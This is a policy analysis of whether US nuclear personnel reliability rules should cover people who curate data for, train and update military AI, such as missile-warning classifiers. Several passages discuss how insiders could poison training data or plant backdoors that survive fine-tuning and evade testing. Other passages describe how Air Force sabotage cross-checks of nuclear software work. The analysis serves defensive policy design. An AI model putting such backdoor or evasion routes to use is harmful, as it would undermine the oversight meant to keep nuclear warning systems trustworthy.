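# Extending nuclear personnel reliability coverage to engineers who build and train military AI

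## Reliability programs for nuclear personnel and the people who build military AI

The US Department of Defense uses the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) to decide who may work with nuclear weapons, the codes and equipment that control them, and specified quantities of plutonium and enriched uranium. Commanders certify each person as dependable and monitor them for as long as they hold the job. The Department of Energy, which designs and builds the warheads, runs a counterpart called the Human Reliability Program (HRP) under 10 CFR Part 712. Both programs guard against insiders, people with authorized access who might sabotage a weapon, misuse a code, or make a serious mistake while drunk, ill or distraught.

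Most people in these programs work physically close to weapons, codes or nuclear material. But the behavior of machine-learning software depends on the examples its developers chose and how they ran the training, so an engineer hundreds of miles from any missile could affect what a warning system shows to the people who advise the president. Should the government put such engineers through the same certification and observation as a missile crew? The candidates are data curators, who select and label the examples; model trainers, who run the training; and the contractor staff who turn the result into working software.

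### How the PRP works

The Department of Defense sets the rules in *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual amended for the fourth time in May 2022. The services add supplements, such as the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024). The department calls the PRP "the commander's program" and holds the commander exclusively accountable for judging who is fit for duty.

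The process begins when officials designate a position as critical, controlled, or neither. Critical positions generally combine access to a weapon with enough technical knowledge to do harm that normal monitoring could miss. Bomber pilots, missile crew members and technicians who replace a weapon's limited-life parts hold critical positions. Crane operators who lift weapons and armed guards assigned to protect them hold controlled positions. Cooks and clerks in the same unit fall outside the program. Officials must keep the number of designated positions to the minimum the mission requires, and they review the list every year.

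A critical position requires eligibility for a Top Secret clearance, and a controlled position requires eligibility for a Secret clearance. The background investigation must normally have closed within the last five years. If a commander needs someone sooner, the manual permits interim certification based on an older investigation, provided a new one is under way. Two people with interim certification may not form a two-person team, in which each watches the other so that nobody works on a weapon alone.

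A clinician the department calls the competent medical authority, or someone trained for the task, then reads the candidate's health records, including mental health records. Only the competent medical authority decides which medical facts bear on suitability. The certifying official, the officer or civilian who judges the candidate's reliability, decides what to do about those facts and also reviews the personnel file and any local information about the candidate's conduct. Military and civilian staff must take drug tests, while contractors follow any testing terms in their contracts.

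The certifying official must also interview each candidate personally, and may not do so as part of a routine orientation for new arrivals. The candidate learns that they must report personal problems that could affect reliability, as well as colleagues' problems. The decision rests on what the department calls "an overall common sense judgment." The official documents the certification, which ends when the person moves to a job outside the program.

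Most of what distinguishes the PRP happens after that point. Under continuing evaluation, the certifying official considers performance at work and behavior on and off duty. By definition, this official has enough personal contact with certified subordinates to evaluate them continually. Supervisors, doctors and peers also report what they notice. On an Air Force nuclear base everyone "is tied into PRP monitoring," Colonel Zannis Pappas said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked*. The program covered 12,000 airmen in 2012.

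For people who don't work under a commander's observation, the certifying official must write an individual plan that gives equivalent confidence in their reliability, using measures such as extra interviews, credit checks, criminal-record checks and additional drug screening. A general officer or a civilian of similar rank must approve the plan, and the Pentagon reviews all these exceptions annually. For contractor employees, the certifying official is a government official named in the contract. An engineer training models at a company's own site would very probably need one of these plans, unless the government stationed a certifying official there.

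When a concern arises about someone, the certifying official can suspend them from PRP duties without starting proceedings to remove them. A suspension lasts up to three months, and the official can extend it in three-month steps to a maximum of a year. Suspension does not necessarily imply wrongdoing. Suspected suicidal behavior always leads to suspension until a mental health assessment is complete, and a course of prescribed medication can lead to temporary removal from duty.

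Decertification is permanent or nearly so. The certifying official gives written reasons within 15 working days of deciding that someone no longer meets the standard. A more senior official reviews the case, and an approved decertification goes on the person's permanent record. The department can reinstate someone once the cause has gone away, but only with approval from the head of the military service or agency concerned. A contractor whose employee loses certification must take that employee off PRP work.

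### Reliability certification and security clearance

Many people who build AI for classified military systems will already hold a clearance, which makes them eligible to see classified information or hold a sensitive post. Central adjudicators decide clearances largely from an investigation file, without working alongside the applicant. Under the PRP, someone who is supposed to know the person also judges whether they are fit for a particular nuclear duty now. An officer with an impeccable record and a Top Secret clearance can still be kept off the missile crew for a month because of a new prescription.

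A person who loses their clearance is automatically decertified from the PRP. The certifying official can also decertify someone on the PRP's own grounds, such as having lost confidence in the person's reliability.

William Henderson, a retired clearance investigator, compared the PRP's criteria with those for security clearances in a 2025 article for ClearanceJobs, a careers site for cleared workers. The suitability factors in the PRP manual largely match the national clearance guidelines, including headings for debt, drugs, alcohol and criminal conduct. The manual adds a heading for sexual harassment and assault but has none for foreign influence, foreign preference or outside activities. It has no heading for allegiance either, though it lists allegiance among the qualities a certified person must have. The clearance process therefore already covers the topics most relevant to a foreign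 intelligence service recruiting an engineer. The PRP adds medical review, day-to-day observation and the power to remove someone from the work at once. Henderson also found that the Army and Navy accept written rebuttals from people contesting removal, while the Air Force allows only a request that a higher authority reconsider.

### Building a machine-learning component

Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote, while a machine-learning component learns its rules from examples, which lets more people influence how it behaves. For example, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes missile-warning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a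 missile. Components like this generally go through the same stages, though Northrop's process may differ in its details.

Engineers start by gathering recordings of real launches and of things that resemble launches, and often add simulated ones. Data curators choose which recordings to keep, clean them up and label each one as a missile or not. Companies often hand the labeling to subcontractors, so this stage can involve many people who have little idea how the data will be used.

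A model trainer then sets up the model and runs the training. The computer shows the model an example, compares its guess with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that the guess would have been slightly better. It repeats this a huge number of times. Nobody writes the resulting rule or can reliably read it from the weights the way one programmer can read another's code.

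Many teams start with a base model that a supplier has already trained on general material, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples from their own task. The supplier's curators and trainers therefore help shape the finished component, perhaps without ever learning where the model was used.

Test engineers count the model's errors on examples that the trainers held back. Software engineers wrap the weights in ordinary code, connect them to sensors and displays, and install the package on the operational machines. When an adversary fields a new missile or a satellite's sensor starts to age, the team collects fresh data, retrains the model and ships an update. With each update, the curators and trainers can again improve or damage the component.

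### AI in nuclear command and control in late 2026

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which the United States receives warning of an attack and directs its nuclear forces. According to the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, NC3 has more than 200 components, and simpler forms of AI already operate in areas including early-warning sensors. Agahi, writing in November 2026, describes the existing warning systems as semi-automated, with machines helping to detect and track possible launches and human operators interpreting the results.

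Officials want to use more AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a conference in 2024 that the command was exploring "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to modernize NC3. In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officials said AI could help speed up decisions, relay orders quickly and securely, process intelligence, and support maintenance and logistics. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration uses AI in modeling warheads, including a digital twin (a detailed simulation) of existing weapons that helps show how they age.

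The officials in TWZ's account ruled out letting a machine decide on its own to use nuclear weapons. They wanted humans always "in or at least on the loop," but "on the loop" is a much weaker requirement, since it means a human supervises a process that can run without them. In 2024, the United States and China declared that AI should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) traces that statement to the belief that people should make the final decision.

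Congress put a version of the principle into law in section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, a statement of policy that the Federation of American Scientists quotes in its memo. It says that AI supporting deterrence should not compromise the rule that people must take "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. The president signed the fiscal 2026 act on December 18, 2025, according to the Federation's *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, singles out five of that act's AI provisions as notable, none of which concerns nuclear launch. The provision most relevant to developers sets physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI systems that the department buys.

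In 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a firmer prohibition. Its draft of the fiscal 2027 act, finished on June 10, would bar the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon," according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee did not adopt a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a bill eight days earlier. The committee's own summary lists testing requirements for military AI, a central repository for incident reports, and an instruction to the secretary of defense to write security standards for AI agents. The launch ban was still a proposal in mid-October, when the full House had passed its bill but the Senate text was still the committee's version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*,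 2026).

These texts deal with the final decision and its execution. They cover the warning components that feed the decision, where AI is already used, in much less depth. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's report of an American launch to be false and chose not to pass it up the chain. His case is the standard argument for keeping a human in the loop, and a good one, but it applies when there is an alarm to doubt. If someone had trained a model to ignore a certain kind of missile, the operator would see no alarm, and a rule about who decides on launch would not help. The Federation of American Scientists' memo adds the problem of automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's output, which makes even a visible error harder to catch.

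### The argument for covering AI developers

No published proposal to extend the PRP to AI developers has come to light, and no published criticism of the idea either. The nearest thing is the Federation of American Scientists' memo. Its central worry overlaps with the PRP's: poisoned training data and tampered code can plant backdoors, hidden faults that appear only when a particular input is present, and the opacity of large models can let them spread unnoticed. Yet the remedies are a common risk-assessment framework, simulated attacks on the AI systems, and a place on the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body that coordinates the two departments' nuclear work, for the Pentagon's research agency and its AI office. Vetting the developers is not among them. The argument for coverage therefore has to start from the PRP's own rules. It goes like this:

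1. The PRP covers people who could tamper with critical nuclear items without anyone noticing.
2. Some AI components are critical nuclear items, or will be.
3. The people who develop those components could alter them without anyone noticing.
4. Reliability screening would lower the risk that they do.
5. Coverage is lawful and affordable.

If all five are true, the government should bring those developers into the program. Each looks plausible, but they have to be true of the same person at once, and for some people only some of them are. For example, a subcontractor who labels radar tracks may have a real opportunity to corrupt them without knowing what they are for, while a government test engineer may know exactly what the component does but have no way to change it.

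The claim about whom the PRP covers is a slightly generous interpretation of the rules. Protection from insider threats is a stated purpose of the program, and the definition of technical knowledge, which helps determine which positions are critical, includes the danger of undetected tampering. But the program also covers armed guards, whom the department certifies because of what they protect, so undetected tampering is a main reason for coverage but not the only one.

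It is harder to say whether AI components count as critical. A model that sorts missile tracks is not a weapon, a weapon part or a launch code, so whether the program covers it would depend on how the department reads the broader language about nuclear command and control equipment. It would also depend on whether AI moves from the sensors toward the systems that carry orders. A model used to study how warheads age is less likely to count as critical. The memo rates that use as lower risk, though it notes that an insecure model could leak weapons data.

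The premise about undetected changes is technical, and evidence could strengthen or weaken it. If testing reliably caught poisoned datasets, developers would be more like escorted visitors, whom the PRP does not treat as having access. If testing usually missed them, there would be much more reason to worry about the individual, but that alone would not show that the PRP is the right response. The program looks for impairment, dishonesty, debt and crime, mostly through people who see the individual often. A patient saboteur who is sober, solvent and well liked might pass every check, though the program is designed to notice problems such as an engineer's personal crisis.

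Extending the PRP to AI engineers would face practical limits. The Defense Department can obtain a service member's health information for PRP purposes without permission, but it needs a valid authorization from a civilian or contractor employee. The requirement to keep PRP positions to a minimum also weighs against covering whole development teams.

If a certifying official concluded that an AI job fitted the existing definitions, it could be added during the annual review of positions. If the job did not fit, adding it would require a policy change by the Pentagon office that writes the policy, because the department forbids its services and agencies to create their own PRP requirements.

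## Access and technical knowledge: the test that decides who is covered

Whether the PRP already covers anyone who builds AI depends mostly on how the Department of Defense defines "access" and "technical knowledge" in the manual's glossary. Access means the opportunity to tamper with or modify a nuclear weapon, a critical component of a nuclear weapon system, or positive control material (the codes, authenticators and certified data that people use to authorize or control nuclear weapons). A person under escort or observation doesn't have access, provided the observers are PRP-certified and could detect a wrong act.

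Technical knowledge means knowing how to deliberately interfere with one of those items in a way that normal monitoring could miss and that could cause one of the harms the department lists: unauthorized pre-arming, arming, release, disablement or detonation, or degraded weapon performance. Knowing how to quietly corrupt an office database does not count.

The manual's table of positions combines the two terms as follows:

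| Access | Technical knowledge | Designation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Critical | Technician who modifies weapons or replaces limited-life parts |
| Yes | No | Controlled | Pilot or loadmaster who transports nuclear cargo |
| No | Either | None | Cook or clerk in a nuclear unit |

Some jobs are covered even if they don't involve access to weapons. Armed guards and people who control entry to weapon areas hold controlled positions, and several command-and-control jobs are critical whether or not the person could touch a weapon.

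### A maintainer, a cook and a transport pilot

A technician who modifies a critical component at a munitions squadron has access, because the work consists of altering the component. The technician also has technical knowledge, because doing the work well means knowing which faults the routine checks would catch, and a malicious modification could disable the weapon. Having both makes the position critical.

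The department lists these technicians as critical, so it evidently doesn't apply the exemption to them, even though a second certified technician normally works alongside and a very literal reading would put each under observation and give neither access. The exemption makes sense for visitors and helpers, but much less for people whose job is to change the weapon.

A cook in the same squadron never gets near the component. Even if the cook spent ten years as a weapons technician and remembers every step, the job falls outside the program, because technical knowledge without access is not enough.

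The program covers jobs that give people access to nuclear weapons, and it is stricter for those who also know how to sabotage a weapon undetected. For example, a pilot who transports nuclear weapons has access to them and could damage them. The department assumes that the pilot lacks the knowledge to sabotage one undetected, so the position is designated "controlled," the less strict category. If the same pilot flies only ordinary cargo, the position has no designation.

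A person has access only if the opportunity comes with their assigned duty. In its 2024 supplement, the Department of the Air Force noted that bomb-disposal technicians have access if they are assigned to a designated response task force, but not if they would only help in an emergency, even though the emergency might put them next to a damaged weapon. This matters for AI because many people could conceivably influence a model, but far fewer have the job of changing it.

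### Entry 12: staff who never touch a weapon

The last entry in the table, which the department labels "Others," comes closest to describing AI developers. Most of it concerns people who affect nuclear command and control from a distance, all of whom hold critical positions.

One part covers people who control or use authenticators and emergency action messages. It also covers people, including contractors, who control or use nuclear-certified computer data, which the department defines as certified media containing nuclear mission or launch control data. A contractor who handles such data while building an AI tool is therefore already in a critical position, whatever the tool does. Another part covers the staff who receive and distribute sealed authenticators.

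The part about "designated NC2 personnel" (nuclear command and control, the term PRP rules use in place of the wider NC3) is broader. It includes people who prepare and produce coding and authentication documents and equipment, or targeting tapes and materials. These workers may never see a weapon or send an order, but the program covers them because a fault they introduce could cause damage later, when someone else uses their work. People who prepare training data raise the same concern. If a company used machine learning to help produce nuclear targeting materials, the engineers involved would arguably hold critical positions under today's rules.

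The same part ends with a catch-all for other personnel who could harm the performance of "near-single-point-failure elements" of the command and control system. A single point of failure is a part whose loss brings down the whole system. The manual does not define the full phrase, but "near" presumably takes in parts with very little backup. The catch-all does not require access, technical knowledge or secrecy, so it can cover a wide range of personnel. But it applies only to a narrow range of equipment, since most parts of a well-designed network have backups.

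If a model sorts missile tracks from one type of satellite, operators can check its output against other satellites and ground radars, so its failure would be serious but not close to total. A model that fused the satellite and radar reports into a single picture, as the Defense Innovation Unit has proposed, would be a better candidate for coverage, because all the independent sources would pass through one piece of software before anyone saw them.

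The department's definition of NC2 is an obstacle to covering either model, however. It lists the materials and devices used for coding and authentication, the communications needed to transmit orders, and targeting data, but not warning sensors. A reader in favor of coverage would answer that the catch-all concerns the "NC2 system," which could mean something larger than the materials and devices in the glossary. That reply is fair but not strong, because the other jobs in the same part all concern orders, codes and targets. The catch-all fits a model that routes or checks launch messages much better than one that watches for launches.

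The clause is also old. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (1993), the directive that governed the program in the 1990s, contained nearly the same words, and its drafters almost certainly did not have machine learning in mind. Officials could still apply the clause to software, but the current text is not evidence of a considered decision to include or exclude AI.

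How officials apply the clause is partly secret. The manual refers to a separate directive on command and control, S-5210.81, for selecting people for designated NC2 positions, and the S prefix marks it as classified. That directive might settle some of these questions.

Designation under this part also makes a person subject to random polygraph examinations limited to counterintelligence topics, which other critical positions do not automatically require. For an engineer whom a foreign service might recruit, the polygraph may be more relevant than the medical review.

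### Components that nobody has installed yet

A model trainer usually finishes work months before the model reaches an operational machine. Does access to the model while it is still a file on a development server count as access to a critical component?

Several features of the rules support counting work done before installation as access. The department's current definition of access doesn't mention installation. In 1993, access meant "proximity" to a weapon or nuclear component that gave a person the chance to tamper with or damage a weapon undetected. The current definition drops proximity, adds modification, and extends to critical components and control material. Entry 12 covers people who produce authentication equipment before anyone uses it. The Air Force allows certified contractors to perform nuclear duties at authorized company facilities, so the program isn't confined to bases.

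But the rules are still written around a physical place. Under the glossary, entering the exclusion area immediately around a weapon counts as access to the weapon unless positive measures prevent that access. The jobs in the table are mostly in units that hold, guard or carry weapons. The Air Force applies its supplement to people who possess nuclear weapons or command and control equipment, and to activities that inspectors have certified as nuclear capable. A company with a half-trained model does not easily fit either description. It is also odd to call a model a component of a weapon system before anyone has decided which system will use it.

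The argument that an engineer has access is strongest when the engineer retrains a model already in service. The engineer may never visit the machine, but the update replaces the old weights as a technician replaces an old part, and the table treats modifications and retrofits as critical work. For a new model, access is doubtful until officials accept the model for a particular system. Someone who corrupted the data a year earlier might have had no access at the time, and might have left the project before that acceptance.

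An AI team could easily fail both conditions of the exemption for people who work under observation. The observer must hold PRP certification, so somebody on or near the team has to be in the program before the exemption can apply to anyone else. The observer must also be able to detect a wrong act, but a supervisor who watches an engineer launch a training run can see the commands without knowing whether the data contain a planted fault.

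Software engineers rarely watch each other work. They review each change after it is written, often before it takes effect. The department's wording, "escorted by or under observation," describes live supervision. Reviewing a change before it takes effect might serve the purpose as well or better, but an official would have to read the text loosely to count it as observation.

### Four AI jobs

Whether officials would class a particular model as a critical component depends on how the military certifies nuclear software. If they did, how would the test apply to the people who built the model?

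The case for coverage is strongest for engineers who fine-tune a classifier, because their job is to change its behavior and they know which cases the testers will check. If a fault they planted could disable a weapon or degrade its performance, they have both access and technical knowledge, and their position is critical.

The test gives a stranger result for an engineer who works on a warning classifier. A corrupted warning model might miss an attack or report one that isn't happening, but neither is on the department's list of harms, and a launch that a president ordered in response to a false alarm would be an authorized launch. The engineer would therefore count as having access but not technical knowledge, and would hold the same controlled designation as a crane operator, despite being an expert in the model that could fail.

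An official who found this absurd could cite another part of the definition of a critical position, which covers anyone who can "directly or indirectly" cause the launch or use of a nuclear weapon. Officials probably reserve that phrase, though, for people much closer to the launch process. Inventing an attack could indirectly cause a launch, but so could a radar designer's mistake or an intelligence analyst's lie, and the department's table lists neither job.

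The best argument against covering the engineer is that fine-tuning happens before the component is operational. That argument is decent for a prototype but weak for an update to a working system.

The contractor who maintains the training code could affect more models than the fine-tuning engineer, because a change to that code could alter every model trained with it. The PRP already includes contractors, so employment by a company would not rule out coverage. But the program generally covers people who can alter a weapon or component, not people who make the tools that others use on it, and training code is a tool that doesn't go into the finished product. The clause about authentication equipment is a partial exception, limited to coding and authentication.

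Whether a contractor is covered should probably depend on what they can do alone. Someone who can change the code that runs the official training job, with no certified person in a position to notice, effectively has the opportunity to modify the component. Someone who contributes to a shared library, which the project team inspects before adopting, looks more like an outside supplier. The two might have the same job title, so officials would have to examine their permissions on the actual system.

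A labeler of sensor data is harder to classify. Labels shape the weights, and a malicious labeler could mark a certain kind of launch as harmless wherever it appeared. If that counts as an opportunity to modify the component, the labeler has access. The labeler is less likely to have technical knowledge, because someone who doesn't know how the model works or where it will be used can't judge what the tests would miss. A labeler with access but no technical knowledge would probably hold a controlled position.

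However, a labeled recording is not a weapon, a component or control material. Tampering with it changes the model only if somebody else trains on it, and a model learns from many labels supplied by many people. The bomb-disposal note also supports excluding the labeler, whose duty is to describe recordings, not to alter a nuclear system. Under the current text, the labeler is probably outside the program. But if the labeled images went into nuclear targeting materials, the labeler would be helping to prepare those materials, and entry 12 would cover the job without proof of access.

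The case for coverage is weakest for a researcher at a base-model supplier. The researcher could in theory plant a fault that survives fine-tuning and appears years later in a nuclear system, but may not know that the military uses the model, and nobody at the supplier is assigned to modify the military's version. The department can apply the PRP to company employees only through a contract, and a general supplier may have no contract that mentions nuclear work. If this researcher counted as having access, so would operating system developers and chip designers. However, if the government paid the supplier to train a special version for a nuclear program, the people on that project would resemble the fine-tuning engineer.

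### Limits on adding positions

The rule that keeps PRP positions to a minimum and the ban on services adding their own PRP requirements both limit any extension.

The sensible reading of the rule about minimum numbers is that officials should arrange the work so that fewer people have access, then certify everyone who still has it. If twenty engineers can alter a critical model and the project needs only four to do so, officials should remove the other sixteen engineers' permissions and certify the four. Officials could misread the rule as permission to certify only those four and leave the other sixteen with access.

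Applying the existing definitions to a new job does not violate the ban on additional requirements, because the positions in the table are only examples.

The Air Force supplement shows how a service can tighten and interpret the Defense Department's rules. It rules out interim certification for controlled positions, although the department's manual permits it. Its bomb-disposal entry also states who the Air Force considers to have access. A service could add a similar note stating that an engineer who updates the weights of a certified nuclear component has access. The assistant secretary responsible for PRP policy would review the note for consistency, but the department wouldn't have to rewrite its manual.

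A service could not go much further. It couldn't make certification mandatory for all data curators on nuclear projects regardless of access, since that would be a new requirement. It also couldn't create a lighter reliability program for AI staff to use in place of the PRP, because the manual lets the services write substitute rules only for the people who guard nuclear weapons. The Air Force has done so for its security forces, who are now in a parallel program called Arming and Use of Force.

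The supplement does not change the definition of access or the text of entry 12. It adds a definition of NC3 as the means of exercising presidential authority and conducting command and control of nuclear operations. Neither the access test nor entry 12 uses that term, so the addition doesn't bring warning software into the program.

The supplement's rules for contractors matter more in practice. Certifying officials must designate contractor positions while the government is setting up the contract, and the contract documents must reflect the designation. Contractors may perform nuclear duties only in nuclear-certified facilities or in cleared company facilities that the Air Force Safety Center has authorized for nuclear work. Converting a military or civilian PRP job into a contractor job also needs the Air Force's written approval that the change is required and essential.

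These rules suit a company that knows from the start that it is building nuclear equipment. They fit badly when a company develops a general tracking model under an ordinary research contract and the Air Force later adopts it for a nuclear system. Nobody would have designated any positions during the most important work. Bringing the team into the program afterward would mean changing the contract and possibly moving the work to another building.

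### Whether the department would have to amend the manual

The manual's fourth amendment, which only updated references and office names, was still the latest in July 2026, according to *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list of manuals from the Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called. The manual implements *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016), a policy instruction last changed in October 2019, according to the department's *DoW Instructions* as of September 2026. The department has written AI rules in the meantime. The list of manuals includes one from December 2024 on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, but the department has not revised the PRP manual to cover such systems.

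Some people can be covered without amending the text. It already covers contractors who control or use nuclear-certified data, and staff who prepare targeting or authentication material, whether or not they use machine learning. It also supports designating an engineer who updates a fielded model, if officials have classed that model as critical. A note in the table would still help, because two certifying officials could reasonably reach opposite conclusions from the current wording.

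An official could try to cover the people who build warning models under the current catch-all, but the definition of NC2 does not include warning systems, so a contractor who objected would have a good argument. The department would do better to amend the text openly, by adding warning systems to the definition or writing a separate entry.

The table already contains a useful template for such an entry. For plutonium and enriched uranium, officials ask whether a person "acting alone" would have the opportunity to divert the material or cause its diversion, not what technical knowledge the person has. An equivalent entry for AI could cover anyone who, acting alone, could change the behavior of a designated model without a certified person being able to detect it. That would include the fine-tuning engineer, the contractor who controls the official training run, and a labeler whose work nobody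 checks. It would exclude a labeler whose work is effectively checked and, unless a contract carried the requirement, the researcher at the base-model supplier.

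## Critical components: how nuclear software is certified and where machine learning fits

Under the PRP, an engineer who updates a model in service counts as having access only if officials treat that model as a critical component. The U.S. Air Force's *Unauthorized Launch, Threat Mitigation, and Launch Action Studies* (2019), an instruction on finding ways someone could launch American weapons without permission, defines the term broadly. It covers any component that could contribute to an unauthorized arming or launch, or to a strike on an unauthorized target, if someone bypassed, activated or tampered with it.

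Air Force and Space Force engineers apply a more exact test to software, taken from the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), last amended in August 2022. The Air Force Safety Center, which approves nuclear software, later gathered more than 80 experts to rewrite this manual, as Segura reported in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*. One aim was to keep up with emerging technology, though Segura doesn't mention AI. The 2022 text still appears to be the current public edition.

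### Following a signal from a person to a weapon

The test starts with critical signals, which are actions or messages that deliberately help to ready a nuclear weapon for use or make it safe. These signals are entering the code that unlocks a warhead, giving the first consent to use the weapon (prearming), arming it, launching a missile, releasing a bomb from an aircraft, confirming the target's location before the fuze can work, and commanding the weapon into a state where it can't detonate (safing).

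An authorized person intentionally initiates almost every critical signal. The weapon system can also issue the safing command itself after a fault, and the Air Force treats the human intent behind that command as implied.

The office that manages the weapon system traces each signal from the person's action to its effect on the weapon. It lists every component on that path, what each one could do to the signal, and what protects the signal. A component has an impact if it interprets the signal, or if it could change the signal in a way that would wrongly activate the weapon or prevent a return to safety. A component that could change the signal has no impact if the receiver can verify that the signal is intact and came from the right source. Software that has an impact, or that could block a safing command, is "nuclear critical."

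Suppose a pilot flips the switch that gives consent to prearm a bomb. One program reads the switch and creates a message, a second converts the message to another digital format, and a third checks it and passes it to the weapon. The programs that create and check the message are nuclear critical. The converter is not, as long as encryption keeps it from reading or meaningfully changing the message. A hostile programmer could still make the converter garble the message, but the weapon would fail to prearm.

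The Air Force generally doesn't consider that a safety problem. Its software manual classifies a weapon's failure to respond to a valid command as a reliability fault, and a weapon staying ready after the operator withdraws the command as a safety fault. The PRP is broader and also covers disabling a weapon or degrading its performance. An engineer who quietly made a weapon useless could therefore worry a PRP certifying official more than the software reviewers, who concentrate on unauthorized use. The U.S. Department of Energy's approach is closer to the PRP's. Its *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved in August, also requires warhead programs to guard against subversion that would block an authorized use or make a weapon less reliable.

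### Three levels of checking

The Safety Center decides how strictly to check each component. The lightest check is regression testing, in which the developers rerun their own tests after a change to make sure it hasn't disturbed any critical signal. The middle level, Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE), uses an independent team that assumes any faults are honest mistakes. In the strictest check, Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), the independent team also looks for deliberate sabotage.

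Software that initiates, affects or validates a critical signal should go through NSCCA. So should any program that shares memory with nuclear critical software, because a fault in one could corrupt the other. An AI tool with no nuclear function could therefore need NSCCA if it shares memory with that software. NSATE is for software in less direct roles, such as carrying targeting data within an aircraft or missile, or testing critical components before technicians install them.

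Software that guards weapons entirely on its own needs NSCCA. If a person takes part, it needs only NSATE, or neither if another government agency has certified it to the Safety Center's satisfaction. An AI system that watched the cameras and locked the doors by itself would thus face a stricter check than one that alerted a guard. The lighter check seems right when the guard can look at the same camera picture and judge for himself, but it would be less reassuring if he saw only the software's conclusion.

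### Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, step by step

In the first step of NSCCA, the program office nominates a checking organization that is independent of the developers in management, funding and technical work, and the Safety Center approves the choice. The checkers can't belong to the developers' company. If both groups are government offices, they can't share a manager below the head of a major command or agency.

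The team breaks the weapon system's safety requirements into individual points to verify. It also writes its own procedures for finding sabotage. The program office may pass along the developers' procedures, but only after the team has written its own, so the developers can't influence the search. The Safety Center approves the plan before the team carries it out.

The checkers then assemble their own tools. For example, they get the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, from its vendor, because a doctored copy from the developers could hide the same fault from both groups.

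Next, the checkers review the source code. They should be able to understand and easily audit all of it, including any code generated by another program. Design documents and models can help, but the checkers shouldn't rely on them alone. They also run the software on hardware equivalent to the operational hardware, with realistic operational data. The Department of the Air Force requires them to verify that the system performs its authorized functions only when authorized, "and nothing else."

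When they have finished reviewing the source code, the checkers should rebuild the software from it and compare the result, bit for bit, with what the developers delivered. If the two match, the developers didn't add anything to the product that was missing from the reviewed code. Throughout, the team has to keep the code, tools and procedures in a version-control system that records who changed what, in a form that nobody can forge or later deny. It also has to protect the check against sabotage.

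The developers never learn how the checkers work, and the checkers' reports shouldn't reveal which procedure found a fault. If a fault looks deliberate, the checkers report it directly to the Safety Center. Every checker signs a nondisclosure agreement, and the developers may not take on a former checker for three years or for the length of the latest software release cycle, whichever is longer. The former checker may still work for the same contractor on a different program. The waiting period presumably keeps someone who knows the tests from helping to write software that gets past them.

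Modified software goes through the certification process again, and the team has to examine every component that interfaces with the changed part. Continuous delivery is the common practice of releasing small updates as soon as they pass the developers' own tests. The Air Force doesn't allow it for nuclear critical software.

### Commercial code and blind buys

Developers may use open-source or commercial software only if they have reviewed all of its source code to the level certification requires. The main exception is for real-time operating systems that have been on the market for at least five years and meet some other tests of maturity.

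The Air Force doesn't certify compilers, but it requires developers to acquire compilers and other translation tools in a way that prevents anyone from planting malicious code in a weapon system. One method is the "blind buy," in which the seller doesn't know that the tool will go to a nuclear program and so can't sabotage only that program's copy.

Blind buying would work quite well for a base model that anyone can download, because a researcher at the supplier could not target a nuclear customer, though they could still plant a fault that affected everybody. It can't work when the government pays the supplier to train a special version. Even where it works, blind buying would not be enough, because the base model becomes part of the finished software, and commercial software needs a full source review.

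### Rules for the programmers

None of these steps depends on the programmers' character. The Air Force's software manual does not require developers or checkers to hold PRP certification.

The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), amended in March 2026, helps explain the omission. Nuclear certification has two parts. Design certification covers equipment and software, and consists of a compatibility check, nuclear safety design certification, safety rules and technical instructions. Operational certification covers the unit that will use them, and includes training, an inspection and personnel reliability. A missile crew member falls under operational certification, while the programmer who wrote the crew's software falls under design certification, which has no personnel reliability component.

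The parent instruction, the Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), calls for NSCCA or NSATE on critical software but adds no reliability requirement for the people who wrote the software. So the Air Force's published software rules don't put programmers in the PRP. The Pentagon's nuclear safety manual, a classified directive or a particular contract could still require them to be in it. The PRP manual might also cover some of these programmers directly, since someone who can modify a critical component arguably has access to it.

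The Energy Department comes closer to a requirement. It requires organizations whose activities may affect the safety or use control of a nuclear weapon to run training and qualification programs based partly on the HRP regulation. The wording is broad enough to include software work, though it does not require every programmer to hold HRP certification.

Programmers are most likely left out because NSCCA is supposed to work even if one of them is hostile. If the checkers can read all the code and rebuild the product, it matters much less who wrote it. A U.S. Department of Energy order sets a similar preference for explosive safety. Engineers should remove a hazard if they can, control it by design if they can't, and rely on administrative measures only as a last resort. Elsewhere, the order lists personnel security as an example of an administrative measure.

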